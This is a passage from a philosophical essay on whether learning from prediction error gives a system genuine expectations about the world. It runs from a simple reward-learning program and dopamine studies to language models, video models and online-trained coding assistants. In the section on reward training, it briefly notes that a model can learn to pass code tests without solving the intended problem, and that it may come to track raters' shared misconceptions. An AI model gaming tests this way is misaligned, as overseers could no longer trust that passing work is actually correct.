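This is a problem for a criterion that requires a system to revise its expectations only when they prove wrong. If "wrong" means false, the program fails the criterion, and so does any animal that learns about an unreliable food source in the same way. If "wrong" means that the input doesn't match the stored number, the program passes too easily, because the reward is always 0 or 1 and the stored number lies in between. Every outcome is then a mismatch, so the word "only" excludes nothing.

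A defender could restate the criterion in terms of long-run averages. If p is the true proportion of rewards, the average change in V on a trial is α(p − V). When V is 0.8, it rises by 0.02 on 80 per cent of trials and falls by 0.08 on the other 20 per cent, so the changes cancel out. When V is 0.6, the average change is +0.02. On average, then, the program's revisions move V towards p and have no overall direction when V equals p. This version resembles Buckner's theory that the direction of learning determines content.

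The restated criterion fits the program, but with a learning rate of 0.1 the number never settles. It keeps varying around 0.8, typically by about 0.09. A programmer could let the learning rate shrink as trials accumulate, but then the program would respond slowly if the machine changed. More seriously, the program can't distinguish a correction from a step in the wrong direction. A loss at 0.8 produces the same error of −0.8 whether the machine is behaving normally or has just broken. A program that also counted the losses in its last hundred presses could distinguish 20 from 60, but this one keeps no such count. Only an observer who knows p can say which revisions were improvements. Beisecker wanted a creature that gets things wrong "by its own lights". The program's tendency to drift back to 0.8 is its own, but on a single trial it can't detect that it was right.

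Perhaps the word "only" was a mistake. One dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who gave an 80 per cent chance of rain, but if she is unsure of her figure, she can reasonably lower it slightly. Her revision uses the new evidence without implying that the first figure was wrong. A learner that revised only when its expectation was false would already need to know what it was trying to find out. It seems better to require that revisions depend on how outcomes compare with the expectation, whether or not the expectation was false.

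### The dopamine recordings

The rule became prominent in neuroscience because Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a signal much like δ in the brains of monkeys. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about the philosopher Nicholas Shea's paper of the same name, describes recordings that Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. The recordings come from dopamine neurons in the midbrain of an awake monkey. A light or a sound came about a second before a squirt of fruit juice, which the monkey got without having to do anything. Dopamine neurons fire at a steady background rate, so the recordings could show a drop as well as a burst.

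The last column below applies the rule, with no discount, to a monkey that has learned the signal, so V is 1 after the signal and 0 before it.

| What happened | What the neurons did | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Juice without a signal | Burst just after the juice | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Signal, then juice | Burst after the signal | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 |
| | No response to the juice | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Signal, but no juice | Burst after the signal | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 |
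| | Drop when the juice was due | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The recordings are strong evidence against the older view that dopamine simply signals pleasure or reward. If it did, the neurons should have responded to the juice whether or not the monkey expected it, and ignored a light that was not itself rewarding.

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman point to evidence that dopamine activity reflects errors in predicting sensory events unrelated to reward, as well as errors in predicting reward. One phenomenon they want to explain is identity unblocking, in which an experimenter replaces an expected reward with a different one of equal value, and the animal then learns about a newly added cue. An error that measured only value would be zero here. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* calls for rival models because some findings are inconsistent with the standard one.

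Identity unblocking suggests that animals can register which reward arrived as well as how much it was worth, which the button program can't do. So even if brains use the program's rule, monkeys' expectations may depend on something the program lacks.

### Can an error signal be about a prediction?

In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2012) argues that these signals represent other representations. He counts a state as a metarepresentation if its correctness condition concerns the content of another representation. For example, a price tag represents a price, and the remark that this price is lower than last week is a metarepresentation because it is about the tag's content. The remark that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag doesn't count, because it is about the tag but not its content.

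On Shea's account, a reward prediction error meets this test. The brain stores a representation of the reward that an action brings on average. The error signal represents that this content differs from the current feedback, and by how much. It is also an instruction to revise the stored representation up or down in proportion. Neither function requires the animal to have concepts. Researchers have found such signals in rodents and perhaps in insects, so if Shea is right, Davidson was wrong to think that only a creature with language can represent its own expectation as incorrect.

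Shea's wording fits the case where the stored number was right. After a loss at 0.8, δ is −0.8, and the stored average does differ from the current feedback by that amount. We shouldn't add, as the blog post does, that the signal shows whether the expectation was correct, too low or too high, because 0.8 was correct and δ is still negative. But the instruction to revise downwards still moves the stored average away from the correct value.

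The argument can't explain how the stored number came to have content, because it assumes that the number has it. Pain and Mann, who extend Shea's argument to predictive processing, answer a similar worry by appealing to structural resemblance. But they point out that the kind of system Shea discusses has no model of causes, only a single estimate of the reward for each action. A single number has no structure that could resemble anything. The button program has two numbers, and the larger one belongs to the button with the larger payout, but that is a very slight resemblance.

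*Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* tries to explain how a system comes to have states that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy. It proposes that these satisfaction conditions arise because parts of the system check its representations for discrepancies. It defends the idea that a mechanical check can have something to do with truth by comparing such checks to proof procedures, which work only on the form of symbols yet are constrained by truth. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because a logician can show that a procedure leads from truths to truths only after she has said what the symbols mean. Subtracting 0.8 from 0 is likewise a check for discrepancy, but it doesn't establish what 0.8 means.

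Carrie Figdor rejects Shea's account for a different reason. In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, she argues that prediction errors are evaluations, which are about something without representing it. A belief ought to match the world, whereas an error signal ought only to give the size and direction of a mismatch, so it can go wrong in a different way from a belief. Suppose the actual difference is −0.8. If a fault makes the signal −0.4, the program's number falls only to 0.76. Figdor calls this an optimistic misevaluation because the signal understates the error. If the fault makes the signal −1.2, the misevaluation is pessimistic, and the number falls to 0.68. She calls a signal that gets the difference exactly right a Goldilocks signal.

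She also objects that Shea's account treats a slightly wrong prediction and a very wrong one as equally false. This seems unfair, since the content he proposes includes the size of the difference. Her objection to the instruction is better, because a brain may ignore an error that is small or unreliable, and it is hard to see what an optional instruction would be. She also argues that a predictive brain sends no signal when its prediction is right, so half of the cases in which the signal might represent a prediction never occur. These last two objections don't apply to the button program, which calculates δ on every trial and always revises its prediction.

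So the program doesn't show whether an error signal is a representation or an evaluation. On both views, the signal is correct when it gives the actual difference between two numbers in the program, which doesn't establish whether either number is about anything outside the program.

### What is 0.8 about?

The code doesn't refer to coins or buttons. According to the blog post, predicting reward isn't an intrinsic property of the algorithm, because what it predicts depends on how somebody has connected it to the world. If an engineer connected r to a sensor that output 1 for rain, the same code would revise its numbers in the same way, and we would say that the program was predicting rain.

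Once the connections are in place, the number might be about the machine or about the program's future input. On the first reading, it is correct if the left button pays on 80 per cent of presses. On the second, it is correct if r will average 0.8 after such presses. If a faulty cable makes r read 1 after every press of the left button, the number will climb towards 1. It will then be accurate about future input but false about the machine, and no further trial will reveal the error. The program's revisions fit both readings, as the beetle's revisions fitted both nectar and a sweet taste.

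People who build such systems usually care about the machine. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes reward learning as unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders want. But if the builders' interests are our reason for interpreting the program's predictions as being about the machine, the predictions get that content from the builders.

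The number also leaves out which food each response earned, information that Colwill and Rescorla's rats had stored. If the left button delivered pellets and the right delivered sugar water, and both were worth the same, the program would store two similar numbers and nothing about either food. When pellets lost their value, it would keep pressing the left button until it received a lower r. So if the number is about a reward, it is about an amount and not any particular thing.

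The best reason for calling the program's number a prediction is that it influences which button the program presses next. Someone who thinks the number is about nothing can describe it entirely in terms of the past, as a weighted average in which the last reward counts for 10 per cent, the one before it for 9 per cent and the one before that for 8.1 per cent, so that the last seven presses supply more than half the weight. But that description omits what the program does with the number. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that content depends partly on what a system is set up to do with a state, as well as on what produces it.

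Shea explains success by representation and failure by misrepresentation, as when a patient's delusions help to explain why his life goes badly. Once the program's number for the left button is reliably the higher one, it succeeds, earning an average of 0.775 a trial, compared with 0.55 for pressing at random. But it would earn just as much if the numbers were 0.6 and 0.5, since its choice depends only on which is larger. Its success is therefore a reason to say that it ranks the left button above the right, but much less of a reason to say that it represents a chance of 80 per cent.

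### Is the error the programmer's?

A programmer decided that a payout should count as 1. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) contrasts such artificial learners with living ones. Assuming a fixed reward function may be useful when designing a system for a well-defined task, but what animals and people find rewarding depends on their current goals. One might conclude that the program's predictions are wrong only by the programmer's standard.

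The contrast is less sharp if animals also start with rewards they didn't choose. De Font Reaulx distinguishes two views of reward. On the nativist view, reward consists of signals from things such as food, sex and harm. On the goal-based view, it consists of achieving goals that a person has acquired, such as truth, fairness or her children's well-being. If nativism is right, evolution set the rat's rewards roughly as the programmer set the program's, and Dennett's challenge applies to both.

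The objection also confuses choosing what a program predicts with determining whether its predictions are accurate. A newspaper editor who hires someone to predict football results chooses what the predictions are about, but the matches determine whether they are right. Similarly, if the programmer had made losing count as 1 and winning as 0, the program would have learned to prefer the other button, but the accuracy of its predictions still wouldn't have depended on what the programmer hoped.

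Besides choosing the reward, the programmer has to decide when an outcome has occurred. LibreTexts' *When, Exactly, is there an Outcome that should Drive Learning* calls this the biggest remaining question for learning of this kind. An outcome might be a teacher's correction, what another person actually says, the effect of one's own action (such as an infant pushing food off a high chair) or simply the next input. In the brain, a burst of dopamine may mark the moment. In the button program, a line of code does so. If the machine takes two seconds to pay and the program reads r after one second, it will miss every payment and read 0. Its prediction will fall towards 0 and its revisions will shrink, so it will appear to be improving even though it is missing the payments.

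The update rule raises a harder problem. Suppose a cautious programmer makes the program learn from losses at a rate of 0.1 but from wins at only 0.05. The number for the left button now hovers around 0.667, where its increases and decreases cancel out on average. We could say that the program is permanently mistaken about a button that gives a reward on 80 per cent of presses, or that its number stands for something other than the average, perhaps a deliberately cautious estimate. The program has no tendency to correct the figure, so by the restated criterion 0.667 is right. Calling it wrong requires a standard that doesn't come from the program's revisions. The football forecaster is different because she understands what she is supposed to predict.

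Learning replaces part of what the programmer put in. After 50 presses of the left button, the starting value of 0.5 contributes only about half of one per cent of the weight in the program's number, and the rewards it has recorded contribute the rest. But the program cannot revise the reward, the moment of the outcome or the two learning rates, and these determine what its number comes to match.

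### Two buckets of water

The program becomes even simpler if we rearrange the rule. When a press ends the trial, V + α(r − V) equals (1 − α)V + αr. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new number is nine tenths of the old one plus a tenth of the reward, so this version of the program never subtracts a prediction from an outcome.

A mechanic could build this program from two buckets of water, one for each button. Pressing a button drains a tenth of the water from its bucket, and a payout adds a tenth of a litre. The heavier bucket tips a beam, which presses that bucket's button, and an occasional knock on the beam causes the random presses. If a bucket holds 0.8 litres, it will hold 0.72 after a loss and 0.82 after a win.

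The buckets press the same buttons as the program in response to the same payouts, and their contents change in the same lasting way. If the program has expectations about the machine, it is hard to deny that the buckets do too. The triviality objection to the learning criterion is that meeting it seems to show very little, because so many simple devices like the buckets do.

One response is to accept the result and put the buckets in the lowest of Beisecker's grades of intentionality, beside the learning thermostat. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) offers some support, although it is about welfare rather than content. It argues that a simple reward learner and a human brain differ in degree rather than kind, since both act in ways intended to further certain goals. A critic could reply that a difference of degree can still be important, and that it is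 misleading to say the buckets intend anything. The buckets' states would also have very little content. At most, they would rank two actions by how much of something followed each, and we would decide whether to count that something as coins or merely water.

Alternatively, we could add a condition, such as requiring the system to calculate an error signal. This would admit the original program and exclude the buckets, but a programmer could then remove the program's expectations by rewriting one line, without changing anything it does. Bickhard's requirement that a system help to maintain itself would exclude both the program and the buckets, but it would also exclude a much more sophisticated program that relied on its owner for electricity.

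Requiring flexibility seems more promising. Suppose another program checks for payouts with a coin sensor, the weight of the tray and the balance of an account, and looks for the fault when they disagree. It stores which button brings which kind of coin, and changes its choice as soon as it needs a different kind. A cable that falsely signaled payouts would soon conflict with the program's other evidence, so its expectations would more plausibly be about coins than about one input. The program could still use the same update rule as the buckets. A defender who adds this condition can avoid the triviality objection, but must give up the claim that learning from error is sufficient, because two systems could correct their errors by the same rule while only one had expectations about the world.

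## Models trained to predict text and video

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has billions of adjustable numbers, while the button program has two. It can explain what uranium is, translate the explanation and change one detail on request. If flexible use of what a system has learned matters, such a model is a much better candidate for having expectations about the world than two buckets of water. But it fits the learning criterion awkwardly, because for most of its training it corrects its predictions without acting on them, and it has usually stopped learning by the time the public uses it.

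### How a model learns from the next token

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the main part of these models' training.

1. The model receives the opening of an existing text, such as "The cat sat on the", and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. The vectors pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "sat" may come to include the fact that a cat did the sitting.
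3. From the last vector, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
4. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its connections) to make that token more probable.

The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", and the text continues with "mat".

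| Next token | Probability before | Actual | Error | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.20 | 1 | +0.80 | 0.32 |
| sofa | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.41 |
| roof | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.27 |

In this invented example, each token has a score that determines its probability, and the training program adds half of the error to each score. The measure of error falls from 1.61 to 1.15. A real model calculates the scores for this phrase from weights that it also uses for other phrases, so the same correction might slightly change what it predicts after "The dog lay on the". If one text in five really continues with "mat", the model has revised a correct probability, as the button program did.

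The next token is already in the text, so nobody has to supply a label. Buckner's objection to answers that come from outside the stream of input therefore doesn't apply to this kind of training. But the training fits the second step of the learning criterion badly, because the model takes no action that its prediction could guide, and the text continues with "mat" whatever probability the model gave it.

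Animals differ from these models in how they can reduce prediction error. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, understand biological intelligence as control of behaviour through accurate prediction. They start from a theory in which an organism can reduce its prediction error by changing either its model of the world or the world itself. For example, someone who expects to be warm can put on a coat. They add that an animal can fit an abstraction to a new situation through direct experience, while AI models often generalise at the expense of detail.

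These points concern only how well a system adapts, and a system that adapts badly could still have states that are about something. A weather forecaster can't change the weather, but her forecasts are still about it. The learning criterion states only a sufficient condition, so a model that fails the second step could still have expectations about the world for some other reason.

### A token or a state of the world?

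The obvious candidate for what a language model expects is a token. The prediction "mat" is correct if the text says "mat", even if the real cat sat on a sofa. Similarly, a model trained on a book of astrology is trained to predict the book's false claims.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model could represent the world in order to predict text. For instance, some grasp of physics would help it predict a physics textbook. Their main example is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any description of a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and three further results suggest how.

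- The researchers trained a probe, a separate small program, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.
- The probe might have been working out the position for itself from a record of the moves, without the model ever doing so. The researchers therefore edited the internal activity to fit a slightly different board, and the model's predictions changed to suit the new board.
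- Every game starts with one of four moves. When the researchers left out all the games that started with one of them, the model still did equally well on those games.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model represents the board. They also think it satisfies teleosemantic theories, because training resembles natural selection. Weights that reduce error persist, much as traits that help an organism do, and this gives the weights a function. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training moves the weights towards lower error, since both processes create a standard of success and failure.

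This is a good answer to the complaint that the model "only predicts the next word". Natural selection favoured hearts because they helped animals leave offspring, but the function of hearts is still to pump blood. The disjunction problem is harder. In Othello, the list of moves determines the position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. Many of the training games came from a program that picked legal moves at random, so there was no physical board for the model to be right or wrong about. The editing experiment is evidence that the model uses an internal state structured like a board, and not just a list of likely tokens, but it doesn't show that this state represents anything beyond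 the game's notation.

Text about cats differs from the Othello lists because real cats helped to cause it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language carries an imprint of the world, and that a model trained on it is one more link in a chain of testimony. Testimony lets people think about enriched uranium even though most have never been near it. Text can also preserve the structure of the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, the numerical colour codes for various reds, and it could then work out codes for blues. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that sharing a structure with the world is enough for content, because it is trivially easy to find some set of things with the same structure.

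Other philosophers think the chain of testimony gives a model only borrowed content. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that training can turn patterns of language into stable structures that affect what a model does, but holds that these structures still get their connection to the world from what humans do, so any reference a model makes is derivative. This conclusion seems hasty if it means that the content isn't the model's own. A child learns about ancient Rome entirely from other people, and we don't say that her thoughts about Rome belong to her teacher. A model trained only on text, though, has no direct contact with anything, while the child has at least encountered stones and roads. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case.

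*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions and other attitudes must determine which of an expression's many possible interpretations is right, and that language models lack the necessary attitudes. But this argument is about the sentences a model produces, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a system's internal states can have meaning even if its sentences don't. Somebody who knows no French can read a French sentence aloud, and she still has beliefs whether or not her words mean anything.

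### Reward training

After training a model on text, developers usually train it further on its own answers. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to a question, and workers rank them by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict these rankings. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

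In this part of its training, the language model acts, and the result changes it. This stage comes closest to meeting the learning criterion, but it is less clear which expectation the reward corrects. Suppose the model writes four answers to one question, and they score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. In one common method, the training program compares each score with the average, 0.5, then makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second alone. The average works like an expectation of reward, but the training program discards it after calculating and using it. In another method, a separate network learns to predict the score, but developers normally leave that network out of the finished product.

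The released model may therefore be like a rat in which reward has only strengthened a response. It might instead contain a state that represents how people will receive an answer, just as the rats that stopped pressing for pellets had stored information about which food pressing produced. Training doesn't require such a state, so researchers would have to look for it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when workers reward a model for true answers, this training gives the model's states a function that involves the world. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must have an appropriate causal and informational relation to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Predicting the next token is a function within language, but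 success at giving true answers depends on facts about the world. If the finished model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it fails at one of its functions and so misrepresents the world. In their 2026 post, they still treat this as their most straightforward argument. They claim only tentatively that predicting text could be enough, and find this most plausible for formal domains such as board games.

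Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals such as the frog, which goes hungry if its detector misfires. A language model is selected for producing acceptable language, and it gets its connection with the world from the people who rate it. Suppose workers rate answers to 100 questions and share a misconception about 10 of them. A state in the model that tracks the truth would earn approval 90 times, and one that tracks what the workers believe would earn it 100 times. If function depends on what training favours, the function is more plausibly to track the workers' beliefs, and then a model that repeats the misconception has made no mistake.

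Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that a system can misrepresent often and still have contents, as prey animals do when they flee from predators that aren't there. That is true, but it doesn't settle which of the two functions the state has. They would do better to point to rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it had trained its R1 model on mathematical problems with answers that a program could check, and on code that a program could run and test. Whether code passes a test doesn't depend on what anyone believes. People still write the tests, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the intended problem, but experimenters also decide when a rat is rewarded for pressing a lever.

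Cojocariu would probably reject this reply, because he thinks an organism achieves grounding by encountering things that matter to it. He infers that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. His argument about raters is more persuasive than this view of grounding, which assumes from the start that experience is necessary and so has little force against someone who thinks learning is enough.

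Wojciech Kryszak raised a simpler difficulty in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post. Engineers also tune an ordinary controller until it guides behaviour successfully, so he asked why the controller doesn't have contents too. Dretske would answer that the engineer's own knowledge explains the tuning. That distinguishes the controller from a language model, whose developers do not choose its weights one by one, but the answer doesn't cover a controller that tunes itself, such as the thermostat that learns when to start the boiler.

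### When the weights no longer change

The weights of an ordinary model stay fixed after release, so if one user tells it that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the next user gets the same model as before. The released model acts on its predictions, which it did not do during its training on text, but it no longer revises them in a lasting way.

A theory based on history can account for a model that has stopped learning, because states that acquired a function in training keep it afterwards, just as a translator's French words keep their meanings after she retires. Error can even be easier to explain once learning has stopped, since Dretske's strict account of indication allowed no mistakes during learning.

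In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) also appeal to a system's history. They imagine a bank's program, SmartCredit, that turns about 100,000 numbers about an applicant called Lucie into a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know why this output means that she is a poor risk. She can't find out by examining the program's ten layers of neurons, because the same network could have learned to predict political affiliation or favourite films. But the developers trained it on millions of old cases, correcting it according to how far its score was from a human assessor's.

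Cappelen and Dever are externalists, meaning they think content depends partly on things outside the system. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a person who knows hardly anything about Aristotle can still refer to him through a long chain of earlier speakers. They think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and that a more abstract version can explain why SmartCredit's output is about credit risk.

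SmartCredit's history, however, offers more than one candidate for what its scores mean. Suppose the old assessors gave low scores to everybody from one district, including people who always repaid their loans. A program that reproduced those scores would match the assessors' opinions but be inaccurate about risk. We could say the scores are about risk because that is what the bank wanted to know, but then their content depends on the bank's purpose, just as the coin machine's content depended on its owners' purpose. Cappelen and Dever may well be right about what a score of 550 means, but that wouldn't make the program mistaken by its own standard.

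It is harder to say what a trained model's states are about if their content depends on the future. On Buckner's account, a state is about whatever further error correction would make it indicate better, and a fixed model will not correct its errors. It would improve if somebody resumed its training, which could be called a disposition to improve, but it depends on somebody else to start the training and choose the text, whereas a dog that meets a decoy corrects itself. Suppose a company keeps two identical copies of a model and plans to train one on medical journals and the other on fantasy novels. A state that responds to "healing" might come to indicate the effects of drugs in the first copy and of spells in the second, but it is hard to believe that the copies already differ in content before this training begins.

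### Revision within a conversation

Another proposal is that a model with fixed weights can revise its expectations during a conversation. Through in-context learning, language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did with the colour codes. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research suggesting that this works like a temporary version of the weight adjustment that happens in training. They conclude that it is genuine learning and may give a model functions that last only as long as the conversation.

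We can describe any learner as following one fixed rule. The model's rule takes the text so far and gives probabilities for the next token, while the rule for Beisecker's beetle takes its whole history of squeezed pods and gives its next act. A sceptic could say that the model has therefore revised nothing, and that the text has simply become longer. But if following a fixed rule doesn't prevent the beetle from revising its expectations, it doesn't prevent the model from doing so either.

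The beetle keeps its altered link after the pod is gone, but the model needs the earlier text, or the vectors it calculated from that text, to keep its change. If a user deletes her correction, the old prediction returns. Still, the change shouldn't be dismissed just because it lasts only as long as a conversation, since some insects live for only a day. It matters more whether the change depends on comparing what the model predicted with what happened, because that dependence distinguished the beetle's revisions from the effects of poison.

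In the 2025 paper *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to a simulated traveller over five rounds. In each round, a model saw three flights that differed in features such as price and number of stops, guessed which one the traveller would prefer, and was then told whether it was right. The traveller's preferences stayed the same, so an ideal reasoner would improve with each round, but the models improved little after the first. The researchers then trained the models to copy an ideal reasoner's guesses, including its wrong early guesses. After this training, the models made better use of later rounds, and some of the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping.

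In the other experiment, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues asked models questions with two possible answers and then gave them advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. The models changed their minds less often when they could see their own first answer than when the researchers hid it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. The models did respond to the difference between their answer and the advice, but not in proportion to the advice's strength as evidence. People are also reluctant to give up their choices, so the models seem to revise their answers poorly rather than not at all, and newer models may do better.

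In both experiments, the models received all their evidence as text, and a user can type "wrong" after a correct answer. Cojocariu thinks that in-context learning is even more obviously confined to language than reward training. That was a fair view of a chatbot on its own, but many systems now run code and read the result. If a program written by the model fails, the error report depends on what the program did.

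Such a system can also save notes. Suppose it fails to reach a server on Monday and writes "use the backup server" in a file that it reads before every task. On Tuesday it goes straight to the backup. Its weights haven't changed, but the model and the file together seem to complete all four steps of the learning criterion. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in these cases belongs to the base model, the temporary state of the whole arrangement, or a loop of actions over time. If revision matters, we need to look at more than the model alone.

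### Systems that learn after release

Some companies keep training a model after people have started using it. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes a model in Cursor's code editor that predicts what a programmer will do next and may suggest it. The programmer then accepts or rejects the suggestion. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and making no suggestion gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so suggesting is better than staying silent only when p is above 25 per cent. Cursor trained the model on programmers' responses and released a new version within hours. It reported that the model eventually made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and that programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

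This nearly meets the learning criterion. The system makes a prediction, acts on it, has its suggestion rejected and is lastingly changed as a result. Cursor's staff run the training, but that needn't matter if we count the training equipment as part of the learner, as we count the rat's reward circuits as part of the rat. Again, it is unclear what the prediction is about. If programmers accept a suggestion with a hidden bug, the reward is the same as for sound code, so the revisions fit better with a prediction about what the programmer will accept than with one about what the program needs.

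Other systems change lastingly without first being wrong about anything. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model read a passage, write study notes on it and adjust its weights using those notes. The model later answered questions without seeing the passage. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 per cent correct answers. The figure was 47 per cent after the model had learned, through reward, to write more useful notes. As it trained on more passages, it tended to forget earlier ones. The reward for good notes depends on success and failure, but the model trains on each new passage whether or not the passage contradicts what it would have predicted.

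### Objects that vanish behind a screen

Psychologists have long tested infants by showing them impossible events, such as the missing toy in Karen Wynn's experiment. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues gave similar tests to V-JEPA, a model Meta had trained on video. V-JEPA learns by predicting the vectors that its own encoder would produce from hidden parts of a video, rather than the hidden pixels.

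1. The model receives the first frames of a clip and predicts vectors for the frames that follow.
2. The researchers run the real frames through the encoder and measure how far the resulting vectors are from the predicted ones. They call this distance surprise.
3. They repeat this along the whole clip, and do the same for a matching clip in which something impossible happens.
4. They count the model as correct if its surprise is greater for the impossible clip. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

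V-JEPA was correct on 98 per cent of the pairs in the IntPhys tests, 66 per cent in GRASP and 62 per cent in InfLevel. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could take video as input, scored much closer to chance. But when Florian Bordes and colleagues tested models on a harder set with more realistic scenes, in *IntPhys 2* (2025), most did no better than chance, while people were almost perfect.

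A large distance between vectors doesn't by itself show that the model expected an object, because a sudden flash or a bad splice in the film would also produce one. IntPhys deals with much of this problem by building clips in groups of four. In the two possible clips, an object is either present both before and after a screen blocks the view, or absent both times. In the two impossible clips, the object appears or disappears behind the screen. Possible and impossible clips have the same endings, so the model can tell them apart only by using information from before the screen came up.

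The state that the model carries over while the object is hidden is better evidence of content than the model's surprise. No light from the object reaches the camera while the screen is up, yet this state still affects the model's predictions. Gładziejewski's condition of decouplability requires this kind of independence. The state might stand for an object that still exists, or only for a patch of colour that usually comes back when a grey rectangle moves away. Researchers could test which it stands for as they did with Othello, by editing the state to fit an object in a different place and checking whether the predictions change to match.

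The tests give less support to the learning criterion. V-JEPA's weights don't change during them, so the same clip would produce the same surprise score the next day. The researchers calculate that score and the model doesn't use it, whereas a surprised infant at least keeps looking.

V-JEPA's training also shows that reducing prediction error may achieve little by itself. A model that predicts its own vectors could remove all its errors by giving every video the same vector, without learning anything about the world. The designers prevent this by taking the target vectors from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which the prediction error doesn't adjust directly. Their choice of this arrangement, as well as the errors, pushes the vectors to reflect what is in the video.

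### Agreement between models, and where content begins

Some researchers take the growing resemblance between different models as evidence that the models have content. A text model and an image model may both represent cats and dogs as more alike than cats and bridges. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that this agreement increases as models get larger and better, and proposed that the models are approaching the structure of a single underlying reality.

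*The Concept of Representation in ML* replies that agreement between two models doesn't show what either represents, since the structure they share could fit many things. It also cites a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models have more chances to agree by accident. When they corrected for this, many of the earlier effects disappeared, though some local similarities remained. The paper recommends asking what a state does for the rest of the system. This is sensible advice, but it may not be enough for a text model, because later layers use a "cat" state to predict words and would use it the same way whether it was about cats or about how people write about cats.

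*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* holds that language models may be the first systems to perform so well without clearly having acquired states that guide them because of what those states are about. It argues that the main theories of content all start too late to explain how a system first acquires such states, because they use concepts that apply only to systems already organised to represent. Even Dretske's learning period requires the right causal and functional organisation to be in place before a state can acquire its function.

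This argument seems to confuse assuming that a learner exists with assuming that the learner already represents something. Before training, a rat's brain must contain connections that reward can strengthen, and a language model must have layers, weights and a measure of error, but none of these has to represent anything. The paper's challenge is still useful, because a language model starts with random weights, and anyone who thinks the trained model represents something should be able to say what training added.

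Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do modular addition, the kind of sum in which five hours after ten o'clock is three. The model first memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. Much later it switched to a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them there, and it then did well on new sums too. The general method is a much better candidate than the memorised list for a representation of how the numbers are related. Reducing errors can't be the only reason the model switched, because it was already answering every training example correctly. The switch was largely due to a penalty on large weights that the researchers had built into the training.
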